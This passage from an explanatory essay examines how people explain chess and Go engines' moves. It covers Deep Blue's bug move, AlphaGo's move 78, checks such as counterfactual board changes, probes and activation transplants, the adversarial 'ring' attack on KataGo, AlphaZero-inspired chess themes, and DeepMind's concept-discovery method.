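| AlphaGo did not expect move 78 | The output of its networks, as Hassabis described it |
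| AlphaGo's estimate fell only at about move 87 | AlphaGo's records |
| Move 79 was the mistake | Analysis by professionals, which KataGo's evaluation supports |
| AlphaGo was confused | Hassabis's choice of word |

AlphaGo's data could show how likely a move was, what the program expected next and when its estimate changed, but every statement about a move's purpose came from a person. Some of those statements were useful, and professionals found the mistake at move 79 without AlphaGo's numbers. Others described the program as if it were a human opponent. When Hassabis reportedly said that Lee had pressured AlphaGo into a mistake, a forum player pointed out that a program does not feel pressure.

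Wu doubts that anyone can give a real explanation of move 37 in words. The difficulty is judging whether the shapes it leads to will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. The lines that follow it are not complicated, and the position has no critical tactics to solve. If professionals today find such a move more natural, he thinks this comes mostly from practice with engines and with opponents who have studied them, and much less from any reason they could state.

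## Checking that the story matches the engine's grounds

Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue. Near the end, two of his pawns were advancing towards promotion. On move 44 Deep Blue moved a rook to d1, which did nothing to stop them. Kasparov pushed a pawn again, and the IBM team resigned.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, explained the move in a radio report by Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a random move, which was very bad. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it.

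According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, as summarized by Collins (2017) in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov supposedly took the move as a sign that the machine could see a checkmate 20 or more moves ahead and was trying to delay it. This explanation is coherent, since a program that calculated that far might prefer an ugly move that loses slowly, but it fits the position badly. The natural alternative was to give check with the rook on f5. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints John Nunn's 1997 analysis of that check, in which White's best reply leads to a line that runs to move 58, with White getting a new queen while Black gives repeated checks.

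In his book *Behind Deep Blue*, Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the builders, confirms the bug. A participant in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quotes the passages. Deep Blue was going to give check on f5 but instead played what Hsu calls an instantly losing move. The same bug, in how the program managed its thinking time, had made a smaller version of the machine give up a pawn in a training game. Joe Hoane, the third builder, fixed it that night.

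The effect on Kasparov is disputed. Campbell theorized that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine and so missed the draw in the final position of game 2. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. Collins reports that Kasparov wrote in his book that he had dismissed the rook move as the kind of inexplicable move computers make in lost positions. TIME magazine adds to the confusion by attributing the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, which came in game 2, to the bug.

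Experts can invent a deep reason for a move even when they aren't playing the match. In the forum thread, Robert Hyatt, the author of the chess program Crafty, at first rejected the idea that the rook move was random. According to another participant, he suggested that it might have been the best move Deep Blue had found, which would have meant an extremely deep search. Hyatt had proofread Hsu's manuscript years earlier but had forgotten the passage about the bug. He accepted the bug explanation once he saw the passage quoted.

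Four checks can expose a false story of this kind. They are listed here from the easiest, which gives the weakest evidence, to the hardest.

### Ask about the rejected move

Explanations usually start by comparing the engine's move with one it rejected, and the same comparison can test the story. The rejected move's score and main line should agree with the reason given. For a finished game, the engine's log may already contain both.

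Hyatt posted Deep Blue's log for move 37 of game 2, when it played Be4 instead of the queen move to b6. The scores appear to be in centipawns and the times in seconds:

| Depth | Leading move | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6 | 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6 | 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Be4, after Qb6 fell to 32 | 37 | 182 |
| 12, unfinished | Be4 | 37 | 199 |

A week after the match, Kasparov said the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" by refusing a decisive short-term advantage. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, quote him and give the programmers' explanation, which is that the search found the queen move to be worse than it had first seemed. The log supports the programmers. Deep Blue preferred the queen move until depth 11, and it changed its choice when the score dropped. (Schaeffer and Plaat put the thinking time at about 15 minutes, which the log does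 not bear out.)

The log does not show which reply by Black caused the drop. Hyatt ran Crafty on the same position, and its score for the queen move fell from 1.13 to 0.51. In Crafty's line, Black exchanges both pairs of rooks and then the queens, and Black's e-pawn never advances. The usual explanation of Be4 is that it stops the e-pawn, which may be a good description of the move and useful to a pupil. But if Deep Blue's search found the same exchanges as Crafty's, it did not reject the queen move because of the e-pawn.

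A second engine's analysis is evidence about the position, not about why the first engine chose its move. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Albert Silver (2015) found that three top engines of the time agreed with Deep Blue's decision, one move before Be4, to exchange pawns instead of playing the queen to b6. One of them, Komodo 8, also gave White a strong advantage after the queen move, provided that Be4 came next. The mistake would have been to take a second pawn afterwards. This corrects the popular story that the queen move was a trap, but it cannot show what Deep Blue calculated in 1997.

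Nobody can rerun Deep Blue's search, because IBM dismantled the machine. A comment on Silver's article, signed by Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, says that IBM eventually published the logs. Other commenters replied that IBM could have edited them. Anyone can repeat a search by a free engine such as Stockfish or KataGo.

### Change the feature on the board

Asking about the rejected move shows what the engine prefers and the lines behind the preference, but not which feature of the position the preference depends on. To test whether it depends on a particular feature, the explainer has to change that feature and leave as much else as possible unchanged.

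Take the earlier case of a knight that belongs on a square because no pawn can chase it away. Suppose the square is d5 and Black has a pawn on a7, too far off to attack the knight. The explainer moves it to c7, from where it can step to c6 and attack the knight. Moving a pawn is better than adding one, because an extra pawn would change the material and so the score of every move. With invented figures, the results might be:

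| Black's pawn | Score of Nd5 | Score of Re1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a7, as in the game | +0.80 | +0.45 | +0.35 |
| On c7 | +0.30 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| On c5 | +0.75 | +0.42 | +0.33 |

With the pawn on c7, the engine no longer chooses the knight move, as the story predicts. But a pawn on c7 also blocks the c-file, and the knight move might have been good because that file was open. In the last row, the pawn is on c5, where it still blocks the file but can no longer move to c6 to chase the knight. The engine chooses the knight move again there, which supports the story about the pawn. If the knight move had still been worse, the open file would have been the more likely reason.

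As with SARFA's saliency maps, the difference between the two moves' scores matters more than either score. Such maps automate a rough form of this test, but only someone who knows the rival explanation can choose a comparison like the pawn on c5.

A result from one position is weak evidence. The engine may switch moves because the new pawn allows a tactical trick unrelated to the knight, so the explainer should read the new main line and repeat the test in several positions. Even if it passes every time, that shows only that the story fits the engine's choices. If two features always occur together on the board, the test can't show which one affects those choices.

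### Look for the concept inside the network

Researchers look for a concept in a network with a probe, a small model that tries to predict from the network's activations whether a position shows the concept. They collect positions that experts or a program have labelled, run the network on each, and record the activations r₁, r₂ and so on in one layer. The simplest probe gives each activation a weight v and adds up:

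s = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + vₙrₙ

The probe answers "yes" when the weighted sum s is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels, and the researchers then test the probe on positions it has not seen. If it does well, the layer contains information about the concept that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) used probes to predict the values of a large set of human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. Many of the concepts were terms from Stockfish's old formula. The probes were accurate for many of these concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and its training didn't reward it for resembling people.

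The researchers also probed AlphaZero's network at different stages of training. Many of the concepts became predictable at around the same time, and AlphaZero's knowledge of openings grew rapidly in the same period. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games from successive stages. He thought the program first learned what the pieces are worth and came to understand king safety later.

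The phrase "the king is unsafe" can correspond to something in the network, which is encouraging for an explainer. But king safety may not be the reason for a particular move, because a network can compute something that has no influence on its choice. Suppose one activation encodes the material balance, another encodes whether a knight has a secure square, and the move depends only on material. A probe would detect the secure square perfectly, but setting that activation to zero would not change the move.

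A network can contain such unused information for several reasons. Some concepts, such as the number of pawns, follow so directly from the input that a probe might find them even in an untrained network. Others correlate with something the network does use. For example, knights on secure squares tend to be far advanced, so a probe for security may actually be detecting how far forward the knight is.

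Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), which used chess, Sudoku and the board game Breakthrough, compares how well probes detect concepts with how important the concepts are to the playing program. The two are only moderately correlated, so a concept that a probe detects may matter little to the program's play. Pálsson also found differences between the knowledge in Stockfish's network and in its handwritten formula, which is another reason not to explain a new Stockfish's move in an old version's terms.

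Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a different kind of network, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching. The six concepts they looked for in its layers included control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares deep in the opponent's half). In the early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, and 50% is no better than guessing if half the positions show the concept.

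The researchers concluded that the network drifts away from human concepts in its later layers, as it gets close to choosing a move. The results could also mean that the network uses a concept early and no longer needs it, or that later layers store it in a form the probes cannot read. One of the three kinds of probe had access to all of a layer's activations, more than 80,000 numbers for each position, yet it did worse than the simpler probes on every concept, probably because there were too few labelled positions to train it. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

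Lomasov and colleagues also tested probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the best probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The paper reports a typical fall of 10–20%, but its table shows falls of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the weakness might also lie in the probes, which were not trained on such positions.

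None of these experiments changed an activation to see whether the move changed with it, so they do not settle what the network used.

### Alter the network and watch the move

The strongest check is to change the information inside the network without changing the board. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) represents a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, which researchers can strengthen or weaken. They can also transplant activations from one position to another.

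Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used transplants in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They wanted to know whether Leela's policy network, which picks a move in one pass, takes account of later moves in the line or relies only on patterns in the current position. They selected about 22,000 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The experiment went like this:

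1. Take a puzzle and make a second version with a small change on the board that spoils the solution.
2. Run the network on both versions and record the activations.
3. Run it again on the original, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the spoiled version.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

If the probability falls sharply, the network's choice depended on the numbers that layer held for that square, whereas little change means the network was not relying on them.

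Transplants had unusually large effects at certain squares, including the square where the player's next move in the solution would land. In a smothered mate like the one described earlier, White first gives up the queen on g8 and then mates with the knight on f7. In such positions, information stored at a square like f7 can therefore affect whether the network plays the queen move now. The researchers also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

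Here the probe shows that the information is present, and the transplants show that the network uses it. In these puzzles, at least part of the follow-up is inside the network, so showing the follow-up can be a faithful way to explain a move even when the engine does not search.

The evidence covers puzzles with forcing solutions, so it provides little information about quiet strategic moves. Transplanting activations from one position into another may also create a mixture that no real position produces, and some of the effect may come from that. Making small changes and comparing the results with those for other squares reduces this problem but does not remove it.

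### A concept KataGo seemed to have

Every Go player has to judge whether a group of stones is safe from capture. KataGo appeared to do this better than any person. It won games that depended on such judgements, and its ownership maps marked safe groups as safe. A player who asked why it had left a group undefended would have got the reasonable answer that the group was alive, so a defensive move would waste a turn.

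Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found positions in which this answer was wrong. They trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program was not good at Go in general, and amateurs beat it easily. It beat KataGo by steering the game so that KataGo formed a large group of stones in a closed ring. KataGo rated the group as safe when it was in danger, and its evaluation fell only when it was too late to save the stones.

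People could learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other strong Go engines.

KataGo may have learned a way of judging groups that works for nearly all the shapes that arise when it plays itself, where rings are rare. In the same way, the rules for noughts and crosses looked complete to someone who had watched only games that opened in the centre. The other checks could easily have missed the fault. In ordinary positions, a probe for group safety would probably have done well, and changing a group's safety on the board would have changed KataGo's moves as expected. An explainer should therefore also try unusual positions, especially ones an opponent would have a reason to create.

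The weakness has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers added positions with ring-shaped groups to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others, training the engine repeatedly against new attackers and replacing the type of network. KataGo's network at the time passed information mainly between neighbouring points, layer by layer, which may explain its trouble with rings, since a chain of stones that closes on itself has no end. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so the researchers trained a Go engine that used one.

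Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped attackers newly trained to beat the defended engine. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring. The transformer lost to them too, so blaming the older type of network was at best an incomplete explanation.

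## Turning many engine games into rules players can use

The four checks apply to one explanation of one move, and nobody can run them during a game. Players need advice they can use in many games. Some experts look for it by studying many games by one engine and noting patterns in its play. AlphaZero's chess games are the best-known case.

In December 2017 DeepMind released ten games from a 100-game match that AlphaZero had won against Stockfish. AlphaZero gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, for a lasting initiative, which most experts had thought impossible against Stockfish. Peter Heine Nielsen, who headed the analytical team of then world champion Magnus Carlsen, recalls in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019) that players searched the accompanying paper for chess knowledge and found a training formula that did not help them.

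### Sorting the games by theme

*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) turns patterns in AlphaZero's play into advice for players. Matthew Sadler is the English grandmaster who complained that engines never state the key point of a position. He and Natasha Regan examined more than two thousand unpublished AlphaZero games. They also had some of AlphaZero's evaluations, and its developers ran test games and positions for them.

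In *Game Changer*, a ChessBase India interview named after the book, Sadler told Pai (2019) that he began by choosing twenty good games for DeepMind's next scientific paper. He noticed patterns in the way AlphaZero built up its attacks, and thought he could explain them without long variations. He then spent every free moment of the first half of 2018 analysing the games. The book arranges them under seven themes:

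| Theme | What Sadler and Regan saw in AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|
| Outposts | It secures strong squares for its pieces, sometimes even for the king |
| Activity | It gives its own pieces more squares and the opponent's fewer |
| The rook's pawn | It advances a pawn on the edge of the board and plants it near the enemy king |
| Colour complexes | It likes positions in which the two sides' bishops stand on opposite colours |
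| Sacrifices | It gives up material for time, for space or to damage the opponent's position |
| Castling on opposite sides | It castles on the queen's side and then attacks on the other |
| Defence | It defends by different methods from Stockfish |

Each game has a name and a list of themes, with the moves that illustrate them. In "Endgame class", AlphaZero, playing Black, had a far-advanced pawn on a3 that Sadler considered one of its strongest assets. AlphaZero pushed another pawn to c5, which drove White's knight from d4, and then let the knight take the a3 pawn. Meanwhile, Black's kingside pawns advanced and shut White's king in. Sadler and Regan list the pawn move to c5 as a sacrifice that reduces the opponent's activity.

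This method can mislead if the expert studies mostly wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that AlphaZero advanced its rook's pawn in 400 games and won 120 of them, and won 180 of another 600 games without the advance. It won 30% of the time in both groups. Someone who studied only the 120 wins would see the advance in every game and might think it caused the wins.

Counting across all the games reduces this risk. Nielsen reports that Sadler and Regan counted the squares available to each king and found that AlphaZero seems to value its own king's mobility much more than traditional engines do. Late in the game, AlphaZero's king has more squares partly because AlphaZero wins more often, and a checkmated king has none. But the count also showed a difference in the opening.

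Sadler and Regan also suggest that AlphaZero's play seems intuitive to people because its search averages over many positions, whereas Stockfish relies on the best line. In one game, after examining only 64 positions, AlphaZero gave White an expected score of 65.7%, which fell between its estimates of 87.1% after one pawn move and 60.1% after the bishop move it had examined most. Sadler and Regan think averaging may steer AlphaZero towards positions that are promising in general. General advice has to work in many continuations too, so it may suit such an engine better. But the effect should shrink in a long search, as it concentrates on the best moves.

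### One pawn on h6

The rook's-pawn theme is easy to follow in "Risky rooks", a 2017 game in which AlphaZero played White. White has a king on g2, queen on d2, rooks on d5 and f3, bishop on b3 and pawns on a2, f2, g3 and h6. Black has a king on g8, queen on h8, rooks on d8 and e7, knight on e6 and pawns on a7, b6, d7, f7, g6 and h7.

Stockfish, playing Black, was two pawns ahead and had just moved its queen to h8, a strange-looking move that Sadler's own engines also chose after six hours of analysis. AlphaZero played Qb4, and Black replied Nc5. White gave up a rook for the knight with Rxc5, and after bxc5 played Qh4, attacking the rook on e7. Black defended it with the other rook, and White put its remaining rook on f6. After Black's Rf8 and White's Qf4, Black's queen had nowhere safe to go.

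Black's queen was trapped. If it moved to g7, the h6 pawn would capture it. If it took White's rook on f6, White's queen would recapture and then give checkmate on g7, protected by the same pawn. Black's king could not move either, because the pawn covered g7 and Black's own pieces filled the other squares around it. At the usual values, Black had 25 points of material to White's 21, but only 16 without the queen.

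White could now take its time. It pushed a pawn to g5 to protect the rook, which freed its queen to capture a pawn on a3. Black gave up its queen for the rook and resigned on move 60.

Sadler described the general plan to Pai. When the enemy king has castled to g8, AlphaZero often advances its h-pawn to h6, which confines the king to the back rank. It then opens lines or tries to bring a rook to that rank. Material matters less than usual, because the king's confinement is a long-term advantage.

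If the pawn were on h5 instead of h6, Black's king or queen could move to g7, and White's queen could no longer give checkmate there. This comparison shows what the pawn does in the position, but not why AlphaZero pushed it to h6 earlier in the game.

### When the rule holds

"Push the rook's pawn to h6" is unsafe advice without conditions, because a Black pawn still on g7 can capture the advancing pawn. To find further conditions, a player has to compare games, and Sadler and Regan help by placing games between people next to AlphaZero's.

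One example is Carlsen's win against Vassily Ivanchuk in 2007, when Carlsen was a teenager. He moved his pawn to h4 on move 15 and to h5 on move 16. Black had already exchanged the knight that usually defends the king from f6, and he could not take the pawn on h4 because White's bishops and knight would have trapped his queen.

In June 2019 Carlsen carried out the full plan against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger. He let Black take a pawn on a2 and then played h4, h5 and h6, driving Black's bishop from g7 into the corner. A white pawn on e5 blocked the bishop's diagonal. Black's king had no legal move, and advancing the f-pawn to free it would often allow a deadly check on the diagonal from a2 to g8. Nielsen considered Black strategically lost, although Black could have been a pawn up and faced no immediate threat. Mamedyarov still drew after 46 moves.

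These three games suggest four conditions:

1. Black's g-pawn has moved to g6.
2. Black has no knight on f6.
3. White can block the long diagonal, so that Black's pieces behind the pawns cannot get out.
4. White can use the diagonal to g8 if Black's f-pawn moves.

In "Risky rooks", White met the third condition with a rook on f6 and the fourth with a bishop on b3. Three games are too few to show how often the plan fails when all four conditions hold, and the draw against Mamedyarov shows that a promising position may still not lead to a win.

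### What players took up

Two months before the Stavanger game, Mamedyarov had a similar chance with Black against Carlsen in Shamkir. He could have advanced his pawn to h3, but he increased the pressure along the h-file in the traditional way and drew. According to Nielsen, nobody considered the idea during the live commentary or the press conference. Stockfish at first rejects the advance and then evaluates it as 0.00, the same as several other moves. A rule can help in such a position, because the engine's score gives the player no reason to prefer any of them.

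In Stavanger, Carlsen told the press, "I have become a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Nielsen also points to Carlsen's choice to castle queenside against Levon Aronian and Fabiano Caruana. Carlsen's king had four available squares in each game, against two for Aronian's and one for Caruana's. García (2020), in *El chip que inspira al genio* ("the chip that inspires the genius"), attributes Carlsen's more attractive style to AlphaZero and notes that he had gone 115 games without a loss, not counting faster forms of chess.

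Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tried to establish that AlphaZero changed how top chess players play. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), treats AlphaZero's arrival as an exogenous shock, an event the players did not bring about. Researchers can attribute a change in play after such an event to the event itself if nothing else that matters changes at the same time. They found that at least the player with the highest classical rating in history, Carlsen, had learned and adopted ideas that AlphaZero had uncovered, and that others "may have".

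This result is narrow, but a later DeepMind paper, *Diversifying AI* (2023), cites it for the broader claim that professional players changed their style after AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. Carlsen also credits other influences. He named Dubov alongside AlphaZero, and in *Lex Fridman With Magnus Carlsen*, a Chess.com report of an interview, he says he benefited a lot from opening preparation in 2019. Some of that preparation came from AlphaZero, including an opening idea from one of its games that he used to beat Maxim Matlakov that year.

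Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, listed the new ideas he had seen from AlphaZero. Pushing the h-pawn was often better than players had thought, and a pawn on h6 was worth more. A queen in the corner was occasionally better than it looked, and some old openings, such as the Queen's Gambit, were good after all. He thought these ideas had contributed far less to the total improvement in play than finding more good players through the internet. He also doubted that they explained much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019.

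*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) gives some support to this view. It covers more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players over four decades and finds that their quality mostly improved steadily, with no distinct jump after neural network engines appeared in the late 2010s. This doesn't rule out a change of style, since players can choose different moves that are about as good as the old ones.

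### New openings in Go

Go engines have also changed opening advice. A stone on the 4-4 point, the fourth line from both edges, leaves the corner open to an invasion at the 3-3 point, the third line from both edges. Players used to advise against invading there early in the game because the invader lives in the corner with a small territory while the opponent gets a wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded early in some of its 2017 games, and professionals soon began to do the same.

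Engines also changed the moves that follow the invasion. In the older sequence, the invader added an exchange on the second line, and the opponent's replies made the wall solid. Engines usually leave that exchange for later, so the wall keeps some weak points. "Invade the corner early" is therefore incomplete advice, because the result depends partly on leaving out the exchange that books used to include, and on whether nearby stones would make the wall useful. A player can check this by comparing KataGo's score lead after the invasion with the score lead after another opening move.

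Advice on thickness, the strength of a solid wall with no weak points, has changed for the same reason. Teachers now put more weight on whether there are opposing stones near the wall to attack, since a wall facing empty space may take too long to make up for the lost corner. Many players have also replaced long memorised corner sequences with short ones that settle the position and let them play elsewhere. But the early corner invasion has also led to some very complicated sequences, such as the flying dagger.

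Players may not learn these openings mainly through rules. A commenter on Henrik Karlsson's essay about Go suggested that it helps to see the engine's sequences and use it to test other moves, even if the learning is mostly pattern recognition. If it is, a professional's stated rule may describe only part of what they learned.

### Human ideas and missing exceptions

An expert who sorts games by theme can find only the themes they recognise. David Silver, AlphaZero's lead researcher, told Sadler and Regan that its network might learn complex features that help it play but are hard for people to interpret. A habit based on such a feature would probably not get its own chapter. Sadler and Regan also compare AlphaZero with earlier champions, including Kasparov, Anand and Mikhail Botvinnik. These comparisons make its play easier to learn from, but anyone looking for them is more likely to notice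 what is already familiar.

Sadler and Regan concede part of this. They write that nobody can reduce AlphaZero's value network to simple rules, such as a knight being worth about three pawns, and that they cannot understand exactly how it thinks. They claim only to show how its plans and attacks develop in its games. Sadler adds in his reply to Pai that familiar ideas can still teach something new. He had thought of restricting the enemy king as something to do when the chance arose, whereas AlphaZero made it the centre of its strategy.

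This is a good reason to teach the rules, but it does not make them faithful explanations of the engine's moves. The probes described earlier found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, which makes it more plausible that some of the themes correspond to something inside it. Finding ideas that have no human name requires searching the network itself.

A more practical problem is that these rules lack exceptions. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that traditional engines applied ideas such as mobility almost everywhere, so their programmers had to give these ideas low weights to limit the damage where they did not apply. A neural network can learn to apply an idea selectively and give it much more weight where it is valid. A player who gives an idea as much weight as AlphaZero does, but without the same selectivity, will overvalue it in positions where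 it does not apply.

Rules can also conflict. Against Aronian, Carlsen brought a rook up the board to attack the king, another of the book's themes, but Nielsen thinks that pushing the pawn to h5 and h6 might have been stronger. Aronian saved the game. A player with the right plan also has to calculate. Against Matlakov, Carlsen chose what Nielsen calls the right plan but carried it out wrongly, missing a much stronger bishop move.

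A post on Lichess compares two versions of a line that differ only in whether a pawn stands on h6 or h7. White has the advantage in one, and Black is much better in the other. The writer thinks people often spot an idea but miss a critical move, and that weighing ideas is often harder than finding them.

Some of an engine's apparent habits may reflect the situation more than a preference. Carlsen took a pawn sacrifice with f4 from an AlphaZero training game and used it against Wesley So. Nielsen explains that the developers had forced AlphaZero into that opening, and it found the sacrifice was Black's best option in a position it rated poorly. The first ten games did much to create the picture of AlphaZero as an aggressive player, and Nielsen thinks the 2018 games still support it. But as Black it prefers the Berlin Defence, a very solid opening, and he concludes that it plays whatever works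 best.

Sadler's later work, *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, also looks at how much depends on the position. It contrasts a position from an engine match with a reasonable version of the same structure from a 1956 game between David Bronstein and Tigran Petrosian. Comparing such positions helps a student see the conditions that a rule leaves out. Chess writers were still discussing the rook's-pawn idea in June 2025, when a Lichess blog published "The Rook Pawn Revolution". A July post on the same blog discussed whether the fundamental strategic principles had lost their importance, and its summary allowed for both principles and exceptions.

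Pai pressed Sadler and Regan on the risk for club players. Sadler answered that tactical blows such as a queen sacrifice are extremely complicated, but many of the strategic themes are easy to understand and try. He admitted that the pawn sacrifices are risky. Regan said she treats the themes as extra options to consider during a game. She might decline a sacrifice she does not understand, or try it in an unimportant game to see what happens.

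## Extracting a new concept from AlphaZero and teaching it to grandmasters

Sadler and Regan collected their themes from AlphaZero's games, so they could find only ideas that a chess player would recognise. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead searched the network without deciding beforehand what to look for. They then showed examples of the concepts they found to four of the world's best players and tested whether the players chose more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, contains some details missing from the published article's main text.

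Schut and colleagues distinguish knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge that only one side has. Probes like those in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* can find only shared knowledge, because someone has to name a concept before looking for it. The researchers wanted to find knowledge that only the machine has. Their main example is AlphaGo's move 37, which is slightly awkward because nobody has shown that a separate idea lies behind that move.

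### Finding a direction in the network

The study defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. The researchers assume that the network stores a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. A direction is a list of weights v, one for each of the layer's activations z. As with a simple probe, the weighted sum v · z measures how strongly a position shows the concept. The researchers call this a strong assumption and accept that they will miss any concept the network stores in another form.

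For a known concept, the weights can come from labelled positions. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), for example, used Stockfish 8 to score 200,000 Lichess positions for familiar concepts and found the matching directions in a Leela network. Nobody can label positions for a concept that has no name, so Schut and colleagues took their comparisons from AlphaZero's search. For any position, the search gives the line AlphaZero would play and many lines it examined but rated lower. If the chosen line follows a plan, the concept motivating that plan should be stronger in the positions of that line than in those of a rejected one.

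Write zₜ⁺ for the activations after t steps of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ for those after t steps of a rejected line. The researchers look for the weights that

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t up to T.

The goal is to find the smallest weights for which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected line at every step. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values tends to set most of them to exactly zero, so the concept depends on few activations. As written, the formula has a useless solution, because setting every weight to zero satisfies all the conditions and gives the smallest possible sum. A working version needs another condition, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.

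Here is an invented case with three activations, two steps and a minimum gap of 1:

| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, chosen line | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Step 1, rejected line | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Step 2, chosen line | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Step 2, rejected line | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Weights of 0, 1 and 2 meet the conditions, with scores of 5 against 4 and 8 against 7, and their total size is 3. A weight of 0.5 on activation 1 alone also meets them, with scores of 2.5 against 1.5 and 3 against 2, and its size is only 0.5. The procedure therefore returns the weight of 0.5 on activation 1.

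The real layers are much larger. The two that the researchers searched have 16,384 activations each, and a line of 15 steps gives only 15 comparisons, which a huge number of directions would satisfy. To narrow the choice, they added lines that AlphaZero had rejected at later points along the chosen line, stopping five steps before its end. This gives at most about 150 comparisons for a 15-step line. The preference for small weights still largely determines which direction is chosen, and the simplest direction may not be the one AlphaZero uses.

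A plan can also aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece. In those cases the researchers reversed the inequality, requiring the rejected line to have the higher score. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

The researchers also tried to start from positions where AlphaZero's knowledge was advanced. They compared two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves. Any concept behind such a difference must have come late in training, and the researchers expected late concepts to be more complex.

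Even a direction that meets every condition may have no influence on the choice of move. The preprint describes a test, concept amplification, that comes closer to showing influence. In its simplest form, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations while the network evaluates a position, and checks whether its moves change. In the invented case, adding twice the vector would raise activation 1 by 1 and leave the others unchanged. If a direction stands for attacking with the rook's pawn, amplifying it should make the network favour advancing that pawn. The test is harder to interpret for a concept without a name, since nobody knows in advance which moves amplification should favour. Large additions can also produce activations that no real position would, as can transplanting activations.

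### Discarding most of the candidates

The search for directions produced many candidates, some of which represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. The researchers first kept only the candidates that another network could learn from examples, called prototypes. These prototypes are positions in which the chosen and rejected lines satisfy the concept's inequalities.

The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the teacher's first choice in fewer than a fifth of a concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it to copy the teacher's move probabilities on some prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the best move in others. About 50 passes through a small set of examples raised a student to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.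 Schut and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how much the student could already know.

For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that studied a concept's prototypes did better than these students, both on that concept and on random positions. The prototypes may therefore simply be good training examples, and part of what the students learned was not specific to the concept.

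The next filter was for novelty. The researchers collected AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games and for positions from grandmaster games, and found the main directions in which each set varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector out of those directions. The novelty score is

error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games.

A concept passed only if the score was positive for every number of directions tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching stage. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching stage and 17 or 18 passed both stages.

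As evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, the researchers count how many independent directions the activations cover in each layer. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 8,269 directions and human games cover 7,857. In layer 23, the counts are 6,771 and 6,544. The counts are almost equal in layers 20 and 21, which are much smaller. Greater variety on the board does not explain the surplus, because human games are very slightly more varied in the raw description of the board.

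Both measures compare games, though, and grandmasters' games don't show everything they know. Players may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it, or avoid it because the follow-up is too hard to calculate. Such an idea could pass the filter as new even though players already know it.

### Four players and three phases

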